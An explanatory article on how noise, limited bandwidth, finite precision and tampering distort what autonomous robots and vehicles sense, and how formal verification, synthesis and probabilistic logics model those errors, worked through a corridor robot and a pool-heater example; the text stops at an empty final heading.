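# Sources of sensing and communication error in autonomous systems and how formal methods model them

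## What distorts the information an autonomous system acts on, and what does a formal proof claim?

An autonomous system is software, usually inside a robot or vehicle, that makes decisions without a human controlling each one. Such systems operate driverless cars, inspection drones and underwater survey vehicles. They rely on sensor measurements and on messages from their own components or other machines, and both can be wrong.

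Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating how a system should behave and proving that a model of the system behaves that way. They appeal to engineers of autonomous systems because a mistake can injure someone and because the usual alternatives, testing and simulation, can find bugs but cannot show that none remain (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*). A proof can show that no bugs remain in the model, but not that the model is realistic.

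### A robot, a box and a distance reading

A robot drives down a corridor towards a box. A rangefinder measures the distance to the box, a controller compares the measurement with a threshold, and the brakes act on the result. The robot's motion changes the distance, and the loop repeats with a new measurement. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical autonomous car, which has more stages. Perception software merges readings from GPS, lidar, radar and cameras into one picture of the surroundings, a planner computes a path from that picture, and a controller turns the path into brake, throttle and steering commands. A value can change each time one stage passes it to the next.

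The robot in this example travels at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). The controller takes ten readings a second, so the robot covers 0.2 metres between readings. A sensible rule is therefore to brake whenever the distance is 1.2 metres or less, because a robot just outside that threshold at one reading still has its 1 metre of stopping distance at the next.

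The *true value* is the actual distance to the box, and the *reported value* is the number the controller receives. If the true value is 1.15 metres but the reported value is 1.25, the controller drives on for another tenth of a second. The robot is then 0.95 metres from the box, too close to stop, and hits it even if every later reading is perfect. Any difference between the true value and the value used in a decision is a *distortion*, and delayed or lost data also counts as distortion.

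### Four sources of distortion

*Noise* is a shift in the reported value caused by the measurement itself, as when a laser pulse bounces off a shiny floor before it returns or a sonar echo smears. The shift may vary from reading to reading or stay nearly constant, as with a badly calibrated sensor.

*Limited bandwidth* makes reports coarse, late or missing. Suppose the link between rangefinder and controller carries four bits per reading, enough to distinguish sixteen values. Over a range of 4 metres, those values lie 25 centimetres apart, so a true distance of 1.15 metres is sent as 1.25. Replacing a continuous value with one of finitely many levels is called *quantisation*. A crowded link can also deliver an exact reading too late. If the system is approaching an obstacle at 2 metres per second, a reading that is 50 milliseconds old overstates the distance by 10 centimetres. If a reading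 never arrives, the controller has to use the previous one or decide without one.

*Finite precision* alters numbers when a computer stores them or calculates with them. For example, a crude controller might keep three binary digits after the point and drop the rest, so that it can hold only multiples of 0.125. It calculates its threshold as the stopping distance plus the distance covered in one cycle, 1 + 2 × 0.1. The cycle time of 0.1 seconds becomes 0, so the threshold becomes 1.0 metres instead of 1.2, and the robot drives on at 1.15 metres even though the sensor measured correctly. Real processors keep many more digits and their errors are far smaller, but they arise in the same way. *Roundoff error* is the difference between a result over the real numbers and the result a computer stores.

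*Tampering* lets an attacker choose the reported value. An attacker who can write to the link can send "5 metres" at every cycle, so the robot never brakes. A subtler attacker adds 10 centimetres only to the one reading where it matters. An *attacker model* is a statement of what an attacker can read, change, block or forge, and how often.

A controller that receives the value 1.25 cannot determine from that number alone whether noise, coarse rounding, delay, roundoff or tampering distorted it. The cause still matters greatly for a proof, because the bound on the error comes from a different place in each case. For noise, it comes from a data sheet or a series of test measurements. The communication link's capacity determines how coarsely values are rounded for transmission, and its traffic affects the delay. The processor's number format determines roundoff, which repeats exactly when the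 same program runs on the same hardware with the same inputs. Tampering has no comparable bound and is limited only by what the attacker's access permits.

In the field, sources of error tend to occur together. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report that treats the assurance of autonomous systems as still unresolved, describes an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes and cables. The vehicle has no GPS, its communications are constrained, it receives new information slowly, and currents push it around. The report also describes a drone for inspecting mines, which has no GPS either and must retrace its path and land safely on its own if it loses signal.

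### What goes into a proof

A proof in this field starts from a *model*, a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings can behave. The simplest kind in Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' survey is the transition system, which consists of states, actions, a relation that lists which states can follow which under each action, starting states, and labels that mark which basic facts hold in each state. For the robot, a state could be a distance and a speed on a finite grid, the actions could be "drive" and "brake", and one label could be "touching the box". If an action can lead from one state to several others, the model contains *nondeterminism*, and a proof must cover every possible outcome.

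Real motion is continuous, so Mitsch and colleagues use a *hybrid system*, a model that combines discrete control decisions with continuous physical motion. The robot first picks an acceleration and a curve. It then moves according to differential equations for at most a time ε, the longest delay the model permits between control decisions. These two steps repeat any number of times. The proof keeps top speed, braking power and ε as symbols, so it holds for every choice of their values.

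The other ingredient is a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must always, eventually or never do. A common language for it is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With $d$ for the distance to the box, the robot's basic requirement is

$$\Box\,(d > 0)$$

or in words: always, the distance is greater than zero. A run of the robot satisfies the formula if $d > 0$ holds in every state of the run. The companion operator $\Diamond$ means "eventually", and $\Box\,(d \le 1.2 \rightarrow \Diamond\, v = 0)$ requires that whenever the distance is 1.2 metres or less, the robot at some later point (or at once) has speed zero.

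The formula $\Box\,(d > 0)$ involves two decisions. The first is to let $d$ stand for the true distance. If the formula used the reported distance $\hat d$ instead, a robot already pressed against the box would satisfy the specification as long as its sensor read 10 centimetres. The second is what counts as safe. Nobody can guarantee $\Box\,(d > 0)$ if the obstacle is a person who may walk into a parked robot. For moving obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues prove, among other properties, *passive safety*, which requires a positive distance only while the robot is moving: $\Box\,(v \neq 0 \rightarrow d > 0)$.

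*Formal verification* proves, mathematically or by exhaustive search, that the model meets the specification. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes the main techniques. A model checker automatically explores every state of the model and, if the property fails, can return a run that violates it. However, the number of states can grow beyond what any computer can search. One of the paper's examples concerns the Robot Operating System, a widely used software layer through which a robot's programs publish data to one another. Researchers modelled only the publishing rates and buffer sizes, and used a model checker to verify that no buffer overflows. Theorem proving instead constructs a proof by logical deduction. It can handle infinitely many states, which makes it suitable for hybrid systems, but it requires more skill to use. Either kind of tool should be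 *sound*, meaning that it never declares a property proved when the property is false of the model. Soundness does not guarantee that the property holds in the real system.

In *synthesis*, the engineer supplies the specification and a model of what the robot and its surroundings can do, and an algorithm either constructs a controller that meets the specification or produces evidence that none exists.

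A *monitor* is a program that checks events or variables from an actual run against the specification, either during the run or afterwards from logs. Luckcuck recommends using monitors alongside proofs because of what he and others call the reality gap, the difference between design-time models and the world the machine operates in. He notes that proofs about a system's decisions assume its sensors are correct. A monitor can detect some cases where they aren't, but it usually depends on sensors itself. *Requirements-Based Monitors for Real-Time Systems* (Peters and Parnas, 2002) defines an accuracy for monitors and examines how realistic input devices limit the conclusions that can be drawn from a monitor's output.

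### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the step from model to machine an exact form. They separate an abstract guarantee $\hat G$, a property of a model, from an operational guarantee $G$, a property of a real system in a real environment. An *assumption* $A$ is the condition that links them:

$$(m, x \models \hat G)\ \wedge\ (u \models A)\ \Rightarrow\ (w, e \models G)$$

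The sign $\models$ means "satisfies". The model is $m$, and $x is the material used to build it, such as calibration logs or training data. The real system is $w$, and $e$ is the environment in which it runs. All four together are $u$. If the model has the property and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system has the property. Used alone, *guarantee* means the abstract kind, which is the property proved of the model, given the assumptions.

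For the robot, $m$ is the equations for driving and braking. The log $x$ records an afternoon of measurements, all accurate to within 5 centimetres. The machine $w$ is a particular robot with its rangefinder, and $e$ is a corridor with a newly polished floor. $\hat G$ states that the modelled robot never touches the box, and $A$ states that every reading lies within 5 centimetres of the true distance. If the polished floor produces an error of 10 centimetres, the proof remains correct, but the robot may crash or may stop in time by luck. The relation is an implication, so when $A$ is false, we can't conclude from it whether the robot will crash.

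Li and colleagues require that an assumption could turn out false. "Within 5 centimetres" can be tested by measurement, but they excluded phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey because nothing would count as a violation. Systems with extra hardware still need assumptions. Marcantonio and Tonetta (2014), in *RedundantSensors*, model a component that uses two sensors to keep its output reliable when sensing fails, and their guarantee depends on assumptions about when failures occur and how the measured quantity varies. Li and colleagues' reading of 104 papers suggests that many authors leave such conditions on sensing unstated.

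A robot arm for capturing space debris, one of the cases in Farrell and colleagues' report, shows the gap in practice. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, checked the design with a program verifier, and attached monitors in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors could detect faults the engineers deliberately introduced. The hardware experiments also exposed limitations behind requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

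### Four ways to put a distortion into a model

A modeller has four options for the reported distance $\hat d$.

| Treatment | The distance reading in the model | What a proof then covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | $\hat d = d$ | A robot with a perfect sensor |
| Allow any value within a bound | $\hat d$ is any number from $d - \Delta$ to $d + \Delta$ | Every possible sequence of readings within Δ |
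| Give it a probability | $\hat d = d + e$, where $e$ follows a stated distribution | Safety with at least a stated probability |
| Hand it to an opponent | $\hat d$ is whatever an attacker picks, within an attacker model | Every attack the attacker model permits |

It is reasonable to leave the distortion out at first. In Mitsch and colleagues' first model, the controller uses the robot's true position directly, which keeps the argument about stopping distances simple. But the assumption $A$ then includes "every reading is exact". No real sensor meets that condition, so the transfer relation, taken strictly, supports no conclusion about any actual robot.

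A later model gives the controller a measured position that may differ from the true one by up to a limit, while the physics continues to run on the true position. This is *bounded error*, which assigns no probabilities to the errors. For the robot in the corridor, a bound of 10 centimetres means raising the braking threshold from 1.2 to 1.3 metres. The robot then stops in time for any error within the bound, but it sometimes brakes with 1.4 metres to go.

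A probability suits errors that are usually small and occasionally large. If one reading in 10,000 is off by more than 10 centimetres, then at ten readings a second that happens about every 17 minutes of driving, mostly when no box is near. Mitsch and colleagues say that putting such a probabilistic limit into their bounded proof would replace guaranteed safety with a probability of safety. Li and colleagues object to papers that do the reverse and turn a random error into a fixed bound, because readers can no longer see how much risk remains. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines the two treatments. It estimates statistical bounds on a neural perception system's error from data, lets them vary with the vehicle's state, and computes which states the vehicle can reach under those bounds.

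The opponent comes from game theory. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe models with two players, the system and the environment it cannot control, in which a synthesised controller has to meet its specification whatever the environment does. For a single reading, this looks much like bounded error, since a proof that covers every value within Δ also covers the most harmful one. But an attacker who controls the link has no reason to stay within 10 centimetres, and if the robot has one rangefinder and no other information, the only safe rule is never to move. A proof of anything more useful needs a different kind of limit in place of Δ, such as "the attacker controls at most one of three rangefinders".

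## How can a proof cover sensor noise that stays within a known bound?

For a proof to cover every reading within a known bound, the robot in the corridor only has to allow a slightly longer braking distance. Sensor noise is harder to accommodate in systems that have no action that is safe in every state, and if the bound is wide enough, no safe controller exists for them.

### The robot as a hybrid program

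Mitsch and colleagues wrote their ground-robot models in *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for proving properties of hybrid systems. It describes a system with a *hybrid program*, which resembles ordinary code but can also contain differential equations and open choices. Reduced to a straight corridor with one stationary box, their model of a robot with an uncertain position is a loop of three steps:

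$$(\mathit{sense};\ \mathit{control};\ \mathit{move})^*$$

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{sense} &\equiv \hat d := *;\ ?(d-\Delta \le \hat d \le d+\Delta)\\
\mathit{control} &\equiv (a := -b)\ \cup\ (?v=0;\ a := 0)\ \cup\ (?\mathit{safe};\ a := A)\\
\mathit{move} &\equiv t := 0;\ \{d'=-v,\ v'=a,\ t'=1\ \&\ v \ge 0 \wedge t \le \varepsilon\}
\end{aligned}$$

As before, $d$ is the true distance, $\hat d$ is the reported distance and ε is the longest time between control decisions. The robot's speed is $v$, its acceleration is $a$, its maximum acceleration is $A$ and its braking power is $b$.

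| Notation | Effect |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | Give $x$ the value of $e$ |
| $x := *$ | Give $x$ any real number |
| $?F$ | Continue if $F$ holds, otherwise discard the run |
| $\alpha;\ \beta$ | Run α, then β |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | Run either α or β |
| $\alpha^*$ | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| $\{x' = e\ \&\ F\}$ | Let $x$ change at rate $e$ for any length of time while $F$ holds |

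The *sense* step models the noise. The assignment $\hat d := *$ picks an arbitrary number as the reading, and the test discards every run in which that number is more than Δ from the true distance. The remaining runs include every possible sequence of readings within the bound, even one chosen to do the most harm.

The same test also states the assumption. What the guarantee is still worth if a real error exceeds Δ is a separate problem.

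A safety theorem in this logic has the form $F \rightarrow [\alpha]\,G$, which means that every run of the program α that starts in a state satisfying $F$ ends in a state satisfying $G$. For the corridor, $F$ can require the robot to start at rest and clear of the box, and $G$ is $d > 0$. The loop may stop after any number of passes, and each stretch of motion may stop at any moment up to ε, so a property that holds at the end of every run holds at all times.

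The controller also has choices. It may brake at any time, stay put if it has stopped, and accelerate if the condition *safe* holds. A proof about this program applies to any real controller that keeps to these options, however it chooses among them. An engineer can also fit a more accurate sensor without repeating the proof, because its readings lie within the old bound.

### The braking condition

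Let $r = \varepsilon v + A\varepsilon^2/2$ be the distance the robot covers if it accelerates for a whole control cycle. For exact readings and stationary obstacles, the condition *safe* is then

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right) r$$

The first term is the distance the robot needs to brake from its current speed. The rest covers the worst case before its next decision, in which it accelerates for the whole of ε. It travels $r$ in that time, and the speed it gains increases its braking distance by $(A/b)r$.

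Suppose a robot is moving at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at no more than 1 m/s² and has a control cycle of 0.1 seconds. The first term is $4/4 = 1$ metre. The distance covered in one cycle is 0.005 + 0.2 = 0.205 metres, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.3075 metres. The two terms add up to 1.3075 metres, so the robot may accelerate only if the box is farther away than that. The earlier threshold of 1.2 metres comes from the same formula with $A = 0$, for a robot that never speeds up.

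To prove that this condition is enough for every run, Mitsch and colleagues use a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. Theirs is

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

so the robot always has more room than it needs to stop. Each of the three control options preserves it:

- While the robot brakes, the distance $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$. The stopping distance $v^2/2b$ also shrinks at the rate $v$, so the gap between them stays the same.
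- While the robot stands still, neither side changes.
- If the robot accelerates for a full cycle, it covers 0.205 metres and reaches 2.1 m/s, from which it needs $2.1^2/4 = 1.1025$ metres to stop. Together these make 1.3075 metres, and the condition required more than that.

The invariant implies $d > 0$, which completes the argument for a straight line.

The theorem by Mitsch and colleagues covers motion in a plane, which takes more work than motion along a straight line. The robot steers along circular arcs. At each decision the program picks an arbitrary obstacle, so the proof covers the nearest one, and the program doesn't have to compute which one that is. Solving the equations of motion would introduce sines and cosines, and no general procedure can decide the resulting arithmetic. They instead proved that the robot stays inside a square that grows around its last position, and they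 checked the whole argument in the theorem prover KeYmaera. Using a square makes the result cautious, because a robot with an obstacle diagonally ahead may need up to 1.41 times the distance that the formula gives for a straight line.

### Ten centimetres of position error

With position error, the condition uses the measured distance instead of the true distance and adds the error bound Δ to the right-hand side. For an error of up to 0.1 metres, the robot may accelerate only if the measured distance exceeds 1.4075 metres.

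The margin is enough because a reading can exceed the true distance by at most 0.1 metres. If the reading is above 1.4075, the true distance is above 1.3075, and the argument for exact readings applies unchanged. If the reading is lower, the robot brakes, which preserves the invariant at any distance. Readings below the true distance only make the robot brake early, at a true distance of up to 1.5075 metres.

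In the worst case, the robot needs the full margin. If an engineer lowers the threshold to 1.39 metres, a reading of 1.40 permits the robot to accelerate, although the true distance may be only 1.30. A tenth of a second later, the robot has 1.095 metres left but needs 1.1025 to stop, so it hits the box.

A long series of bad readings is no worse than a single one, because the robot takes a new measurement in every pass and the invariant concerns the true distance. This holds for a rangefinder, but not for a vehicle that estimates its position by adding up its own movements, as an underwater vehicle without GPS may have to. That vehicle's error grows until something corrects it, so a fixed Δ is valid only for a limited stretch of travel.

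Mitsch and colleagues proved the theorem for passive safety with obstacles that move at speeds up to $V$, and the box is the case $V = 0$. A person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second can cover 1.15 metres while it reacts and stops, so the threshold grows by that distance, which is large compared with ten centimetres of sensor error.

### Weak brakes and an inexact speedometer

The robot's commands can go wrong as well as its measurements. On a slippery floor, the wheels deliver only part of the braking that the controller requests. Mitsch and colleagues multiply the requested acceleration by a factor that may take any value from a lower limit $\Delta_a$ up to 1, and the model picks a new factor in each control cycle. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at full power on good ground and then has to brake on bad ground. For a stationary obstacle, and with $r$ as before, the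 condition becomes

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b\Delta_a} + \left(1+\frac{A}{b\Delta_a}\right) r$$

The formula keeps the full acceleration $A$ but reduces the braking power to $b\Delta_a$. If the brakes always deliver at least 80 per cent of the requested braking, the threshold rises from 1.3075 to 1.58 metres, and at 50 per cent it rises to 2.41 metres. A position error adds the same margin at any speed, but weak brakes lengthen the braking distance by an amount that grows with the square of the speed.

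A third theorem covers errors in the measured speed. The controller assumes the highest speed that the reading and its error bound allow, so it treats a reading of 2 m/s with an error of up to 0.1 m/s as 2.1 m/s. The threshold is then 1.425 metres. The model still requires one exact measurement, because the robot tests whether its true speed is zero before it chooses to stand still. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a robot should know when it has stopped, which is reasonable for most wheeled robots but is still an assumption about a sensor.

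Each of these theorems adds one kind of error to the same base model, but a real robot has all three at once. The arguments combine easily for motion in a straight line. With a position error of 0.1 metres, brakes at 80 per cent and a speed error of 0.1 m/s, the threshold is about 1.83 metres. Combining them for motion along curves would need a separate proof.

### What the margin costs in speed

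The braking condition can be solved for speed to give a speed limit for a given amount of space. Mitsch and colleagues calculate this limit for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds. It may travel at up to 1.48 m/s if the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, and at up to 0.61 m/s in a doorway that leaves 0.25 metres.

Those limits assume exact readings. If the position error can be up to 0.1 metres, the same formula gives a limit of 1.42 m/s in the open corridor, about 4 per cent lower, and 0.45 m/s in the doorway, about a quarter lower. A fixed error therefore reduces the limit most in tight spaces, where a robot also has the least room to choose another path.

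Better controller design can recover some of the lost performance. In the first models, the robot checks only whether full acceleration would be safe, and if it isn't, a moving robot must brake as hard as it can. In a refined model, the robot checks the acceleration it plans to use. With exact readings and a box 1.25 metres away, the first controller must brake hard, while the refined one may coast for another cycle because coasting requires only 1.2 metres. The refined condition is longer, and Mitsch and colleagues had to prove it separately.

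### Rewriting a controller that ignores the error

In the robot's case, a person found the corrected condition and a theorem prover checked it. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) automates the correction for discrete models. Its method takes a controller designed for perfect readings and a description of the possible errors, then rewrites the controller so that it stays safe despite those errors.

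They use Event-B, a modelling language in which engineers refine an abstract model in steps, proving at each step that the more detailed model conforms to the previous one. An Event-B model consists of variables, invariants and *events*. Each event has a guard, the condition under which it can occur, and an action, which changes the variables.

The example is a pool whose temperature must be between 30 and 40 °C after each turn of the controller. Before the controller's turn, the temperature may change by any amount. The controller has three events: heat the water if it is below 30, cool it if it is above 40, and otherwise make any change that keeps it in range. Exactly one of these events is possible at each temperature.

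The first step of the method gives the model two copies of the state, one true and one perceived. The guards of the controller's events use the perceived copy, and its actions change the true copy. The safety invariant refers to the true copy. In the robot model, the controller tests the perceived value $\hat d$, and the physics runs on the true value $d$.

The result is usually unsafe. If the sensor can be off by 3 degrees, water at 32 °C may read as 29 °C. The controller then heats the water, and at a reading of 29 °C it may add as much as 11 degrees, which takes the water to 43 °C.

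The second step repairs the model by looking for readings that leave more than one event possible. A reading of 29 means the true temperature lies between 26 and 32, so the right event could be "heat" or "keep in range". Kobayashi and colleagues give such readings their own event and define its action in one of two ways.

*Action-preserving* rewriting permits only changes that are correct under every event that might apply. Water at 26 °C needs at least 4 degrees of heating, and water at 32 °C can be heated by at most 8, so any increase from 4 to 8 degrees is correct for both events and every temperature in between. The original controller could have made the same change, so each run of the rewritten model is also a run of the original, and the original safety proof still holds.

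If the events share no action, the fallback is *action-repurposing* rewriting. It may use an action outside the situation the engineer designed it for, but only if the result is safe for every possible true temperature.

A case study uses the two methods to determine how much sensor error the pool can tolerate. It adds an energy-saving rule to the controller that limits temperature changes to 4 degrees per turn when the water is already in range. The tool generates the rewritten model with the sensor error left as a symbol, Δ, and Kobayashi and colleagues then solve the model's conditions by hand.

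If the original actions are kept, the largest tolerable error is 2 degrees. With that error, a reading of 28 could mean any temperature from 26 to 30. Water at 26 needs 4 degrees of heating, and the energy-saving rule permits at most 4 degrees for water at 30, so heating by 4 degrees suits both. With an error of 3 degrees, a reading of 27 could mean 24 or 30. Water at 24 needs 6 degrees of heating, but water at 30 may receive only 4, so no amount of heating suits both.

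With repurposed actions, the limit rises to 5 degrees. The possible true temperatures then span 10 degrees, exactly the width of the safe range, so a single change can still move all of them into it. However, the controller loses the energy-saving rule at uncertain readings, and may heat water by more than 4 degrees even when it is already warm enough. A buyer can weigh that loss against the price of a more accurate sensor.

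The method applies only to models that move in discrete steps, so it doesn't cover what happens to the water during a turn. It can also turn a controller with $n$ events into one with up to $2^n - 1$, one for each combination of events that a reading might leave possible. The tool removes combinations that can't occur. With an error of 3 degrees, for example, no reading leaves both heating and cooling possible.

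### Building a controller that expects noise

Synthesis constructs a controller from the specification instead of starting with an existing one. In *Latticed-LTL Synthesis in the Presence of Noisy Inputs*, Almagor and Kupferman study synthesis for a many-valued version of linear temporal logic. In this logic, a formula gives each run a value from a finite *lattice* rather than only true or false. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The simplest lattice is the scale from 1 to $n$, on which "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and "not $i$" is $n - i + 1$. The engineer specifies which values are acceptable.

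A *noise function* describes the errors by listing, for each input the system can read, the inputs the environment may have sent. The controller must achieve an acceptable value on every sequence of true inputs consistent with what it read.

In one of their examples, a server receives requests and answers them with grants, and both the importance of a request and the quality of a grant run from 1 to 10. The rule "if there is a request, grant it" is read as "no request, or a grant", so its value is either the grant's quality or 11 minus the request's importance, whichever is larger. With a target of 6, the server can ignore a request of importance 5, because 11 − 5 = 6. Now suppose the channel can change the importance by up to 2. A request that reads 5 may really be a 7, and ignoring it would give the rule a value of only 4, so the server has to provide a grant of quality 6 or better. Such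 grants can have a drawback, as the robot's early braking does, because another part of the specification penalises long runs of high-quality grants, which are expensive.

To construct the controller, Almagor and Kupferman first translate the formula into a *universal automaton*, a machine that may follow several paths through the same input sequence and accepts it only if every path succeeds. To account for noise, the automaton follows the paths for every true input that the noise function permits for each input it reads, which requires no extra states. They then convert the automaton into a deterministic one and treat it as a game between the system and its environment. If the system has a winning strategy, that strategy is the controller.

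The problem is complete for the class 2EXPTIME, meaning it can be solved in doubly exponential time and is as hard as any problem in that class. For a lattice with $m$ values and a formula of length $n$, the algorithm takes time $2^{m^{O(n)}}$. Synthesis with exact inputs is in the same class, so noise does not make the worst case fundamentally harder. This isn't obvious, because the usual way to handle hidden information makes the game exponentially larger. Even with perfect sensors, though, doubly exponential growth can make synthesis infeasible.

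Sometimes an existing controller is good enough and no new one has to be synthesized. Almagor and Kupferman prove that, for values on a scale from 1 to $n$, changing every input by at most γ changes the value of a formula by at most γ. A controller that guarantees a 6 with exact inputs therefore still guarantees at least a 4 if the inputs can be off by up to 2. The result helps with graded goals such as quality of service, but it is useless for a strict requirement such as $\Box\,(d > 0)$, which is either true or false, because a change of one step can turn true into false.

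### When the bound is too wide

If the pool's sensor can be off by 6 degrees, a reading of 35 could mean any temperature from 29 to 41. These temperatures span 12 degrees, so no single change can bring them all into a safe range 10 degrees wide. Earlier readings don't help, because the water can change by any amount before each turn. Therefore, no controller is safe for every reading within this bound. Kobayashi and colleagues recommend a better sensor or a weaker safety requirement.

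The robot never reaches this point, because braking is safe in every state that satisfies the invariant. Braking also needs no sensor reading, so the robot can fall back on it whatever the bound. But a wide bound can prevent the robot from ever moving. If the position error can be up to 0.25 metres, a robot in the doorway with an accurate reading of 0.25 may never set off, yet it still satisfies the safety theorem. Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robots can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection, but the models in those proofs use exact positions, so they do not establish how much error a robot can tolerate and still arrive.

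Almagor and Kupferman describe an extreme case in which a channel may flip any bit it carries. Every sequence of bits could then be a distorted version of every other, so they conclude that no non-trivial specification is realisable. This holds even if the channel flips only one bit in a million, because rare and common errors count the same under bounded error. They therefore also solve a version in which each error has a probability and the aim is to find the controller most likely to meet its specification.

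## What can be guaranteed when errors are random or come from learned perception?

When engineers know how likely each error is, they can prove how likely a system is to stay safe, giving rare errors less weight than common ones. When a neural network processes camera images, nobody knows those probabilities in advance, so any guarantee depends on test data and on whether the data resemble the conditions in which the system will run.

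### Updating a belief

A *belief* is a probability distribution over the states a system might be in. Suppose the robot in the corridor has a detector that reports only "obstacle" or "clear", and before any reading the chance of an obstacle ahead is 0.1. If there is an obstacle, the detector reports it with probability 0.9. If there is none, it raises a false alarm with probability 0.2. After one "clear" reading, Bayes' rule gives

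$$P(\text{obstacle} \mid \text{clear}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.01}{0.73} \approx 0.014$$

An "obstacle" reading would have raised the chance to only one in three, because obstacles are rare here and false alarms are not.

An early attempt to build this calculation into a logic of action came from Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, a preliminary version of which appeared in 1995. In their logic, a noisy reading is an action with two values, the number $x$ that the sensor displays and the true value $t$. The robot sees only $x$. The engineer supplies a likelihood $\ell(x,t)$, the probability of reading $x$ when the truth is $t$, and the belief after the reading follows as a theorem:

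$$\mathrm{Bel}_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Bel}(t)\,\ell(x,t)}{\sum_{t'} \mathrm{Bel}(t')\,\ell(x,t')}$$

In one example, a robot starts with probability 1/2 of being at position 10 and 1/8 of being at each of 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor is right half the time and otherwise reads one too high or one too low, with equal probability. After a reading of 11, position 10 is still the most likely, with probability 4/7 against 2/7 for position 11. After a second reading of 11, both positions have probability 4/9.

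A bounded-error model can't reproduce this gradual shift. Bacchus and colleagues consider a sensor that may be off by up to 2 and a series of readings that all fall between 2.8 and 3.1. From the bound alone, the robot can conclude only that the true value lies between 1.1 and 4.8, and a hundred more readings of 3 would not narrow that range.

The accuracy of the update depends on the likelihood, which has to describe the sensor and its surroundings together. In another of their examples, a sensor can detect a book in a room only when the light is on, so a robot that detects the book should also conclude that the light is on. By the same reasoning, failing to detect a book is weak evidence that it is absent if the room may be dark, and a detector's "clear" reading is weak evidence that a corridor is empty if the camera can't see there.

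### Why partial observation makes proofs hard

A *partially observable Markov decision process* also models decisions. It has states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a probability for each observation given the state. The controller cannot observe the state directly, so its policy chooses actions based on the history of earlier actions and observations. *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2019) makes the standard simplification of replacing this history with the belief it produces.

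Beliefs are compact, but there are infinitely many of them. Even with two states, "obstacle" and "no obstacle", the probability assigned to "obstacle" can be any number from 0 to 1. If an engineer has fixed a controller with finite memory, a model checker can still treat the combined system as an ordinary Markov chain. Deciding whether a good enough policy exists is harder.

Whether some policy reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold is decidable for a finite model with a time limit, because there are finitely many policies to compare. With two possible observations, two actions and ten decisions, a policy must fix an action for each of 1,023 histories, so there are $2^{1023}$ policies. Without a time limit, the question is undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can answer it for every finite model. Whether a policy can reach the goal with probability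 exactly 1 is decidable even then, because the answer depends only on which states remain possible, and a finite model has finitely many sets of states.

Practical methods therefore restrict the model. Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues assume linear motion and Gaussian noise, so a Kalman filter can track the belief as a mean and a covariance, which measures the spread. The filter needs sensor readings that aren't available during planning, so they assume that the most likely reading will arrive at each step. They acknowledge that this simplification can make the planner miss valid plans.

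### Requirements on beliefs

The same researchers later used *probabilistic signal temporal logic*, whose formulas describe beliefs directly. Each basic formula requires a linear condition on the state to hold with at least a given probability. Operators with time limits, such as "always" and "until", combine these formulas.

For the robot, a natural condition for accelerating at 2 metres per second is that the true distance exceeds 1.3075 metres, the threshold from the worst-case proof, with probability at least 0.99. If the belief about the distance is Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation σ, the condition becomes

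$$m \ge 1.3075 + 2.33\,\sigma$$

With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the robot needs an estimate of at least 1.54 metres. If further readings reduce the deviation to 5 centimetres, 1.42 metres is enough.

A planner can exploit this by sending a robot to gather information. In one example from *Active Perception and Control from PrSTL Specifications* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2021), a robot has to stop inside a square target half a unit wide. Its initial position estimate is exactly at the centre, but with a variance of 0.1 in each direction, the probability that it is on the right side of each edge is only about 79 per cent. The specification requires 95 per cent. Measurements are poor around the target and better in a lit area several units away, so the planner drives the robot there to measure its position more accurately, then brings it back. In a second example, a robot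 arm has to look at the place where it will put a puck before grasping the puck, which then blocks its camera.

*Gaussian distribution temporal logic* also expresses requirements on distributions. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe it in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* as a way to combine belief-space planning with local feedback control. Their case study uses a related logic to limit uncertainty. The robot may not leave an area until the spread of its position estimate is small enough, and it must drive slowly whenever the spread is large.

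The percentages in such formulas are easy to misread because they apply to each boundary and each time step separately. In the target example, a robot centred on the target and exactly 95 per cent sure of each of the four edges has a probability of only about 0.81 of being inside the square. The robot also has up to 240 time steps to reach the target, and it must be 99 per cent sure of each safety boundary at every step. If the risk were a full 1 per cent at each step, and independent from step to step, the robot would get through all 240 steps with a probability of about 0.09. Position errors usually persist from one step to the next, so the true probability would be higher, but the formula doesn't determine it.

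These formulas also describe the robot's belief about its state. If the real noise is twice as large as the modelled noise, the Kalman filter computes too small a spread, and the robot can satisfy its specification while standing outside the target.

### Why a camera does not fit a noise curve

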